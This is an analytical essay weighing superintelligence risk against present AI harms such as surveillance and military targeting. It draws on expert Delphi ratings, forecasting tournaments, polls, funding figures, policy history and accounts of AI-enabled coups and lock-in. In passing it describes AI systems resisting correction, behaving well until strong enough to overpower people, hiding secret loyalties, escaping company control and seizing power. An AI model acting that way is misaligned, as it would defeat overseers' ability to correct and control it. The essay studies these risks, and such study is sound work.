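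There can be no direct evidence in advance that a superintelligence would defeat human efforts to control it. The argument that it would is an extrapolation: software can copy itself, work without rest and act in thousands of places at once, and a system better than any human at hacking, persuasion and planning would find weaknesses that its guards had missed. However, it would depend at first on power stations and chip factories run by people, who would also have other AI systems to help them. Those systems would be less help if they were trained the same way and shared the same faults. The superintelligence might also not need to fight if companies and governments had already handed it so much of their work that switching it off would cause severe disruption.

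### Would the loss be permanent?

El Louadi's remaining phenomenon, intractable lethal misalignment, has not appeared. That is reassuring only to the extent that such misalignment would have appeared by now if the argument were right. He counts sixty years without a runaway AI as evidence against one, but for nearly all of that time no machine could carry out a long task on its own. If misalignment were lethal and impossible to correct, people might not survive the first clear case of it.

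So far, people have been able to learn from AI failures. Cotra writes that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. If AI improves gradually, people may have many more such failures to learn from before any they cannot reverse. They may have few if AI improves very quickly, or if a capable system behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower them. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how many chances to learn people will get.

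Losing control also comes in degrees. The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, distinguishes three senses in which AI could disempower humanity and argues that many cases would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. People might, for example, leave most economic decisions to AI and still be able to take back control. The loss would be permanent only if the AI kept people from regaining control, so this premise depends heavily on the claims that it would resist correction and could do so successfully.

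A few philosophers reject the last step for other reasons. Some think that bringing future people into existence does not make the world better, and others that wiser and more numerous successors might replace humanity without any overall loss. On these views, extinction could be much less bad relative to other disasters, but even someone who gives no weight to future generations has reason to care about the death of everyone now alive.

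## How do experts and the public rank these dangers?

The evidence for superintelligence risk is mostly extrapolation, while present harms are documented mostly through case reports and incomplete counts. One way to compare these dangers is to ask AI risk researchers to rate them all on the same scale.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to rank these dangers. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks over the five years to September 2030.

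### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repetition lets anyone who misread a question correct their answer. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the whole panel's ratings and other members' comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

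For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of that outcome. The catastrophic level began at one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. It also included less tangible harms, such as a "total surveillance state" or authoritarian lock-in, a political order so secure that later generations cannot change it. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, which co-led the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied.

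The experts rated the AI risks twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency.

### What the experts expected

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the risks.

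| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control it.

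The order of the risks is not reliable. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%). The five risks with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

The top ranking of "dangerous capabilities" supports neither side of the dispute, because the category covers AI that could cause mass harm through human misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is also a broad category that includes malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems like Lavender or Maven are at best a small part of it.

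MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also splits surveillance between two categories. "Loss of privacy" covers AI systems that leak personal data or infer private facts without consent, while malicious surveillance is grouped with disinformation and influence campaigns. Neither category was among the five with the highest average severity, though the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. The interactive charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* cover all 24 risks.

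Safeguards reduced the chance of catastrophe most for competitive dynamics, by more than half, followed by nearly half for misalignment and about 40% for power centralisation. With safeguards, the chance was still 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for environmental harm. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which reinforces their advantage, and that technical fixes alone will not remove that advantage.

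These reductions are hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few company policies. Some of the high-rated risks may also have fallen further only because their ratings started higher.

A separate question asked every expert to choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. This question is better for comparing risks, because the same people considered all of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), the category that includes surveillance (22.1%), and then loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The experts agreed little on priorities, since nearly three-quarters of them did not choose even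 the leading risk.

They agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they assigned high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while rating AI users and the public as the most vulnerable.

### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means here

The study's main finding was that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. Its definition of catastrophe included human extinction, but also a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. They also concede that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because the 17% for misalignment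 doesn't separate extinction from other catastrophes, it is not an estimate of superintelligence risk.

The scale also leaves out much of the case for putting present harms first. The next level down, "severe", covers rights violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions of people, and about a hundred to a million deaths. The mass detentions in Xinjiang and the strike on the Minab school would probably belong there. People who prioritize such harms do so largely because they have already happened, which a table of the chances of something worse doesn't take into account.

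The researchers told MIT Sloan (*International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026) that the percentages should not be combined, because the risks overlap. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but a single attack with an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies could cause either.

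The five-year horizon excludes any catastrophe after September 2030. If the forecasts of superintelligence by 2028 are right, that period still includes some of the risk from superintelligence, though many people in 2025 would have said it included almost none. The panel finished before AI agents escaped OpenAI's control in May 2026, so its members might give different answers now.

The panel was not a random sample of experts either. The researchers are known to have invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered or came through professional networks. About 79% of the panel were from Europe or North America. For most questions, each risk was rated by its own specialists, and people often study a danger because it worries them. The 125 who said they knew about misalignment overlapped only partly with the 66 who said they knew about inequality and employment, so a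 gap of a few points between two risks may reflect who rated them.

### Why forecasters gave much lower numbers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced far lower estimates. Specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, argued over their forecasts for several months. According to Saeri and colleagues, estimates from such tournaments of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The top of that range is about one-sixtieth of the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

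Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi threshold, and no financial loss or collapse of democracy would qualify. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT.

Estimates also depend on who is forecasting. In the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question, and months of argument did little to bring their estimates closer. This eightfold difference is large, but it could not explain the gap with the Delphi study by itself.

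Superforecasters' records are a reason to trust them on elections and wars, which happen often enough for people to learn from their mistakes. AI has been harder for them to forecast. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts, it found that both groups had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad later than it did, and that the superforecasters were further off. This doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction, because they may understand the technology better and still be too ready to expect disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias in their own panel.

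*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of a broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. More than half also thought that false information, authoritarian control of populations, and worsening inequality each warranted substantial or extreme concern. These answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since, but they suggest that AI researchers worry about both extinction and present harms.

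### Which premises divide people

None of these surveys can explain why one person says 0.1% and another 20%. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. They used language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted these into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and values.

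They then paired every optimistic argument about a danger with every pessimistic one and identified the premises that contradicted each other. If resolving one disagreement would also resolve another, they counted only the first as a root disagreement.

On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. Current facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments. On jobs, 48% of the root disagreements were about forecasts, 38% about cause and effect, and 7% about values.

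The AI scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems helping to block attacks by bad ones. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

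Optimists and pessimists about AI's effect on jobs often did not contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues found that conclusions directly conflicted in 82% of the pairs on existential risk but only 37% of those on jobs. An economist who thinks AI will make society richer and another who thinks it will hurt a particular group of workers could both be right. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent help for those it harms, which is partly a question of values.

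Language models did nearly all of this sorting, though two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues report that an earlier project, in which opposing experts debated AI risk for months, also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. However, podcast guests do not represent the public, and a show that favours technical arguments may attract people who share many values.

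A more important limitation for comparing dangers is that the study did not cover surveillance or war separately, and covered only the reasons people disagree about a single danger at a time. Two people could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about which danger should come first, because one cares more about people suffering now and the other about preventing extinction. New evidence would help settle LeCun's dispute with Yampolskiy, but not this disagreement over priorities.

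### What the public thinks

In the Blue Rose Research poll of September 2026, 64% of respondents thought AI would likely threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% expected both, so a large share of the public does not treat the two dangers as alternatives.

The questions were about how likely each outcome was, and one set a deadline while the other said "eventually", so the 16-point gap does not show that people care more about jobs. A person could be certain of job losses and still think a small chance of extinction mattered more. The firm has also been accused of asking leading questions, which is another reason not to rely on the exact percentages. To measure public priorities better, a pollster could give people a list that included surveillance, military use, job losses and loss of control, in random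 order, and ask which the government should deal with first.

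## Does attention to superintelligence come at the expense of present harms?

Gebru and colleagues, *Nature* and O'Sullivan have all made some form of the distraction claim, which is that attention to superintelligence leaves present harms with less attention than they would otherwise get. People can worry about extinction and jobs at the same time, and the Blue Rose poll suggests that many Americans do, but senators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets.

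Unequal funding does not by itself show that attention to superintelligence takes money from work on present harms, because that depends on what funders would have done otherwise. Suppose a foundation gives $8 million a year to research on controlling superintelligence and $2 million to groups fighting facial recognition. If it would have given those groups all $10 million had nobody warned about superintelligence, the warnings cost them $8 million. If it would have spent the $8 million on malaria nets instead, the warnings cost them nothing. If the foundation became interested in AI only because of the warnings, the groups gained $2 million.

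### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

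In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about AI's immediate dangers, another about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms, the likelihood of each harm within ten years, or its impact if it happened. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

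The table shows how far reading about existential threats moved the average rating. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck.

| What people rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 in Study 1 (p below 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
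| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe when they answered on the five-point scale. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.25).

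One result fits the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The drop was about 5% of the scale's range and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (0.05). But Study 3 found a slight rise that could easily be chance. It had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one drawn at random. Half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, so the results could both be right if only British readers react this way, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

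People also started out more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. In Study 3, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought those harms more likely, though they expected both kinds to have about equally large impacts.

Participants read only five headlines, so the experiments cannot show how years of extinction stories affect readers. They also cannot show what happens when an editor with room for one more story chooses one about superintelligence over one about a wrongful arrest, because the researchers decided what everyone read. The ratings didn't force participants to choose between dangers, since a person could give every danger the highest rating. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi emphasise are bias, misinformation and job losses, so their results provide less evidence about surveillance and war.

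In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risks, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one had to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

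Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

The test did not include surveillance as a theme, and weapons of mass destruction are a poor proxy for targeting software. A forced choice also produces a loser even if every message is persuasive. Wording affected the results too, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The test also predates the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction has captured the public's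 attention at the expense of everything else.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider themselves part of the AI safety community. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think the resulting pressure for regulation would also reduce catastrophic risks. If campaigners take that advice, people worried about superintelligence will fund publicity about some present harms. That publicity would not necessarily help people whom governments watch or bomb, because campaigners would choose the harms that most voters can imagine happening to their own families.

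The group's earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Every AI danger therefore competes for public concern mostly with problems that have little to do with AI. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first international safety summit, but rose in late August 2025, after news stories about suicides involving chatbots.

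### Research

Research time is easier to crowd out than concern, because a scientist who spends a year on one problem cannot spend that year on another. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers have become. They use "AI safety" to cover technical robustness, keeping AI systems to their intended goals, and existential risk, and "AI ethics" to cover fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate social effects of algorithms.

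Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those containing at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to check whether each was really about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety keywords as purely safety, those with only ethics keywords as purely ethics, and those with both as mixed. They then built a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

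Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a group, either safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. When they randomly shuffled the group labels in the same network, the figure was 21.5%. So the two groups are further apart than chance would explain, but not enormously so.

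The links between safety and ethics researchers run largely through a few people. Most of this concentration comes from having a few very prolific authors, as any research network does, and little of it from a rift between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller find that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled.

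Many researchers also work on both safety and ethics. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were classified as mixed, 27% as purely safety and 22% as purely ethics. A single keyword from the other list was enough to classify someone as mixed, so the count is generous, but the two groups do appear to overlap.

Even if safety and ethics researchers never collaborated, that would not mean safety was crowding out ethics, because both fields could still be growing. Researchers who collaborate closely can also compete for the same grants. Over the whole period there were 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers, so safety had not taken over these conferences. Together with the mixed papers, they made up only 6% of the 12 conferences' papers. New safety researchers may well come from the fields that produced the other 94%, and ethics loses nothing if they would otherwise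 have worked on making image generators faster.

The near tie may overstate ethics' share of research, since the study left out preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. It is also weak evidence of how much attention the particular harms at issue here receive. A paper on fairness in lending counts as ethics but has little to do with surveillance or war, and a paper on making today's chatbots harder to trick can count as safety but has little to do with superintelligence.

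Someone could test O'Sullivan's complaint that money draws young researchers to superintelligence by tracking individual authors from year to year and counting how many moved into safety from ethics and how many came from elsewhere. Until someone does, the claim that safety research crowds out ethics research is plausible but unproven.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new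 organisation for research on preventing misalignment.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders as of 1 November. Manifund itself distributes AI safety grants. The entries add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, and the funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff to give the money away. These totals are rough because some funders pass money to others on the list and many entries are estimates. The second-largest entry, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is a guess, and the foundation has not yet published a list of its AI safety grants.

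Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have received perhaps a billion dollars. That figure therefore looks too low if everyone who works on AI safety is counted among them, but not everyone should be. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for instance, also deals with AI's effects on young people, and a new German fund on the list also covers the concentration of power.

Work on present harms has less funding. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, would spend $500 million over five years. The money covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only part will go to work on surveillance or war. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports the first joint grants. Ten organisations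 received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Another $3 million is for a project to give communities a say in how AI is used, and $10 million is for applicants yet to be chosen. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announced a further $2 million for AI Now's work on national security, one of the few grants plainly about the military.

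The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026 and less than the single grant to Resolution. The true gap is probably smaller, because civil-liberties groups such as EPIC also spend some of their general funds on fighting AI-enabled surveillance. Nobody seems to have totaled that spending.

Government budgets are far larger than either. DefenseScoop's *DOD plans largest ever investment drones anti drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack. Almost all of the increase would go through one office. That office's budget would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

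The Pentagon may not get the $55 billion it wants for drones. *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that most of the money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June, senators who control defence spending had made such a bill less likely. The Senate Appropriations Committee has since put nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into its regular defence bill, which lists drones among its priorities, but it is unclear how much of that is for autonomy. Surveillance spending is even harder to total because it is spread over many contracts, such as Palantir's for ImmigrationOS.

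| Who pays | Latest figure | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety funders | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Reducing dangers from advanced AI |
| Humanity AI foundations | $500 million over five years | Reducing present harms and giving the public more say |
| The Pentagon | $53.6 billion requested for 2027 | Developing, buying and supplying drones and autonomous systems |

The Pentagon money in this table pays for building military AI, not for reducing its harms, so the table doesn't show that those harms already get far more attention than superintelligence. The military spending that does reduce harm pays for people who check targets and investigate strikes, and the Pentagon has cut most of its civilian-harm staff. There is no sign that concern about superintelligence contributed to that cut.

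Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a more detailed argument that philanthropy has its priorities wrong. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a donor multiplies even a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. Müller and Spielkamp think research on extinction risk and research on present harms could be complementary in principle, but not while the biggest donors reason in a way that always puts extinction risk first. They argue that these donors have "outsized resources" and priorities that suit Silicon Valley.

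As evidence, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 overview and appears to cover several years, so it is a poor measure of annual spending. They are right that the imbalance is large, and newer figures would have supported them better, since Coefficient Giving committed more than that in a single month.

Whether AI safety funding crowds out work on present harms depends on what its donors would have funded instead. A donor who reasons as Müller and Spielkamp describe would probably turn to pandemics or nuclear war before facial recognition. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal work, and says it is significantly increasing its giving to both this year. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big AI safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were long-standing ones,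 and that little money had come from donors new to the cause. So the growth in safety funding does not seem to have come from the foundations that pay for work on present harms.

Those foundations have also kept giving. In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to such work, though without a timetable. The Humanity AI pledge is more than twice as large. The foundations might have given more without the warnings, so this does not rule out crowding out. But if talk of extinction had severely reduced funding for this work, its funders probably would not have more than doubled their pledge.

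Crowding out is more likely in hiring. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries to compete for talented people. Their main rivals are presumably AI companies, but a civil-liberties group funded by $500,000 grants has to hire from some of the same pool. Crowding out could also become more likely as new donors appear. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money, and warnings about extinction could most easily draw donors away from surveillance or war if they have not yet chosen a cause. The imbalance may also be a reason for the next donor to choose a less crowded problem, but that argument is about where money does most good and does not depend on whether attention to superintelligence distracts from present harms.

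### Law-making

Attention to superintelligence would most likely displace attention to present harms in policymaking, because summits have a fixed number of sessions and legislatures a fixed number of days. The clearest example is the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risks were related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said this was because other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but otherwise it postpones action on present harms.

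However, governments still addressed present harms at home. President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In the same months, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

Müller and Spielkamp suspect that money bought influence over this agenda. They note that a fellowship programme backed by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI policy forums. This shows access, but the forums' topics don't support the claim of influence over the agenda, since only one of the nine forums was mainly about doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with workers, elections, privacy and copyright.

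Roytburg and Miller also see the split among researchers repeated in policy. They say the international AI safety report of January 2025 concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics did roughly the reverse. This is too harsh on the safety report, which has sections on bias, privacy and the labour market. Britain's AI Safety Institute is a better example of the split. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on bias. But those risks include crime and cyberattacks, which are also present harms.

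The events of 2025 offer a rough test of whether attention to existential risk displaces attention to present harms. If it does, lawmakers should have given present harms more attention once they lost interest in existential risk, a shift Brookings described after the Paris summit. Instead, protections against both weakened. In January President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had dealt with both, and according to EPIC, DHS withdrew its limits on face recognition the following month. A single change of government is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government's general willingness to regulate AI matters more than how it divides its time between dangers.

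Governments would also hesitate to restrict AI-enabled surveillance and military use even if superintelligence received no attention, because they use the technology themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

Focusing on future systems did weaken some measures. Concern about those systems seems to have shaped the voluntary commitments of 2023, which O'Shaughnessy criticised for leaving out existing products. It is unclear whether companies would have accepted a broader agreement.

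Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once made the distraction argument. In 2025, he said he had been wrong about both public opinion and the coalitions that influence policy. He thought that since Biden's order, people concerned with safety and those concerned with ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Narayanan remains sceptical of superintelligence, so he had no obvious reason to defend the people who warn about it.

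### Do companies talk up extinction to avoid regulation?

The corporate-interest argument adds to the distraction claim that companies have a motive to focus on extinction rather than present harms. Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company's profits are safe if AI stays under control, and that if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to care about them. Worrying about extinction therefore lets a company look responsible at no cost today, while rules on how it treats its users or workers would cost it money immediately.

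The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and the 2023 commitments show how a company can gain when officials look beyond its current products. Some AI safety funding is also tied to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which may become the second-largest funder of AI safety, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Not all funders have such ties. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, by default, gives any shares it acquires in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that its policy funding does not depend on those companies' success.

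But AI companies have mostly not welcomed laws aimed at extinction, as they should if extinction talk were mainly a corporate tactic. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill meant to make developers guard against AI-caused catastrophes such as mass casualties, and the governor vetoed it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe new US political spending groups that aim to elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI. Companies would have little need for such groups if they believed fear of extinction protected them from regulation.

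Some executives have also made the distraction argument. In 2023, Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend so much time on extinction. One could as easily use the corporate-interest argument to accuse Meta and Cohere of playing down the risk of extinction to avoid a pause in AI development.

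The people who warn most insistently are also unlikely spokesmen for the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building their most ambitious product. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. A six-month pause would have cost the leading laboratories a great deal.

A weaker version of the argument, that companies can use a fear they did not invent, is more plausible. Large companies can afford expensive safety requirements that would put a small competitor out of business. An executive may also sincerely worry about superintelligence and still prefer rules for future models to rules for existing ones. Lawmakers can guard against this by asking whether a proposed rule would require a company to change anything it does now.

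## Could surveillance and military AI themselves lead to a permanent catastrophe?

A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, and its rulers would want facial recognition and weapons that always obey. People who make the distraction claim treat surveillance and military AI as separate from existential catastrophe. But if these tools can lead to a permanent catastrophe, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and the two camps have less to disagree about.

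Several writers have tried to trace how this might happen. Their accounts differ on whether power ends up with a small group of people, with nobody, or with AI systems.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Every dictator depends on people who could refuse to help. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the parliament building where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

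Tom Davidson and co-authors argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. The process could begin innocently, with a government using AI to save money on policing, defence and administration. As machines take over more of the work, fewer people are left who could refuse an order. Someone at the top then has to make the systems personally loyal. A president might order it, or an engineer at the company that trains the systems might hide the loyalty where inspectors would not find it. When the coup begins, the systems arrest or disable the opposition, and the plotters don't need anyone else's cooperation.

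The early steps are already visible. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition were hiring fewer officers a year later. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and obscures who is accountable for them, but does not create them. Accountability matters here because officials have a reason to refuse an order if they may one day have to answer for obeying it.

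The later steps are much less certain. No government has machines that could hold a city against its own population. Drones need people to charge, repair and launch them, and those people can refuse too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not enough to show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. A plotter would have to get past courts, rival agencies and other armed forces, some of which would have their own AI.

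AI would remove the check that comes from soldiers refusing orders, though that check has never been reliable. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other units carried out the massacre.

A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then very easily take power for itself.

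### Could such a regime last for ever?

A coup is a permanent catastrophe only if it leads to lock-in, and past dictatorships have ended. The economist Bryan Caplan reviewed the main totalitarian cases in a post for Econlib (2005). Military defeat ended Hitler's Reich after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

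Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He thinks their survival depends on succession. Later leaders may not share the founder's ruthlessness, especially if they have seen how people live elsewhere. Sealing the country off would prevent such exposure but leave the country dangerously far behind its rivals. In a 2010 Econlib post, he argues that the Soviet Union fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was not evil enough to hold on to power. He leaves out other causes, including a failing economy, but AI might remove the weakness he describes.

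AI systems do not die, so a regime could use them to keep an oppressive order unchanged for millennia, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A founder could leave instructions for AI to enforce, and no successor could soften them. AI might also make isolation easier, because a country that used AI for most of its research could keep up with its rivals without sending scientists and officials abroad.

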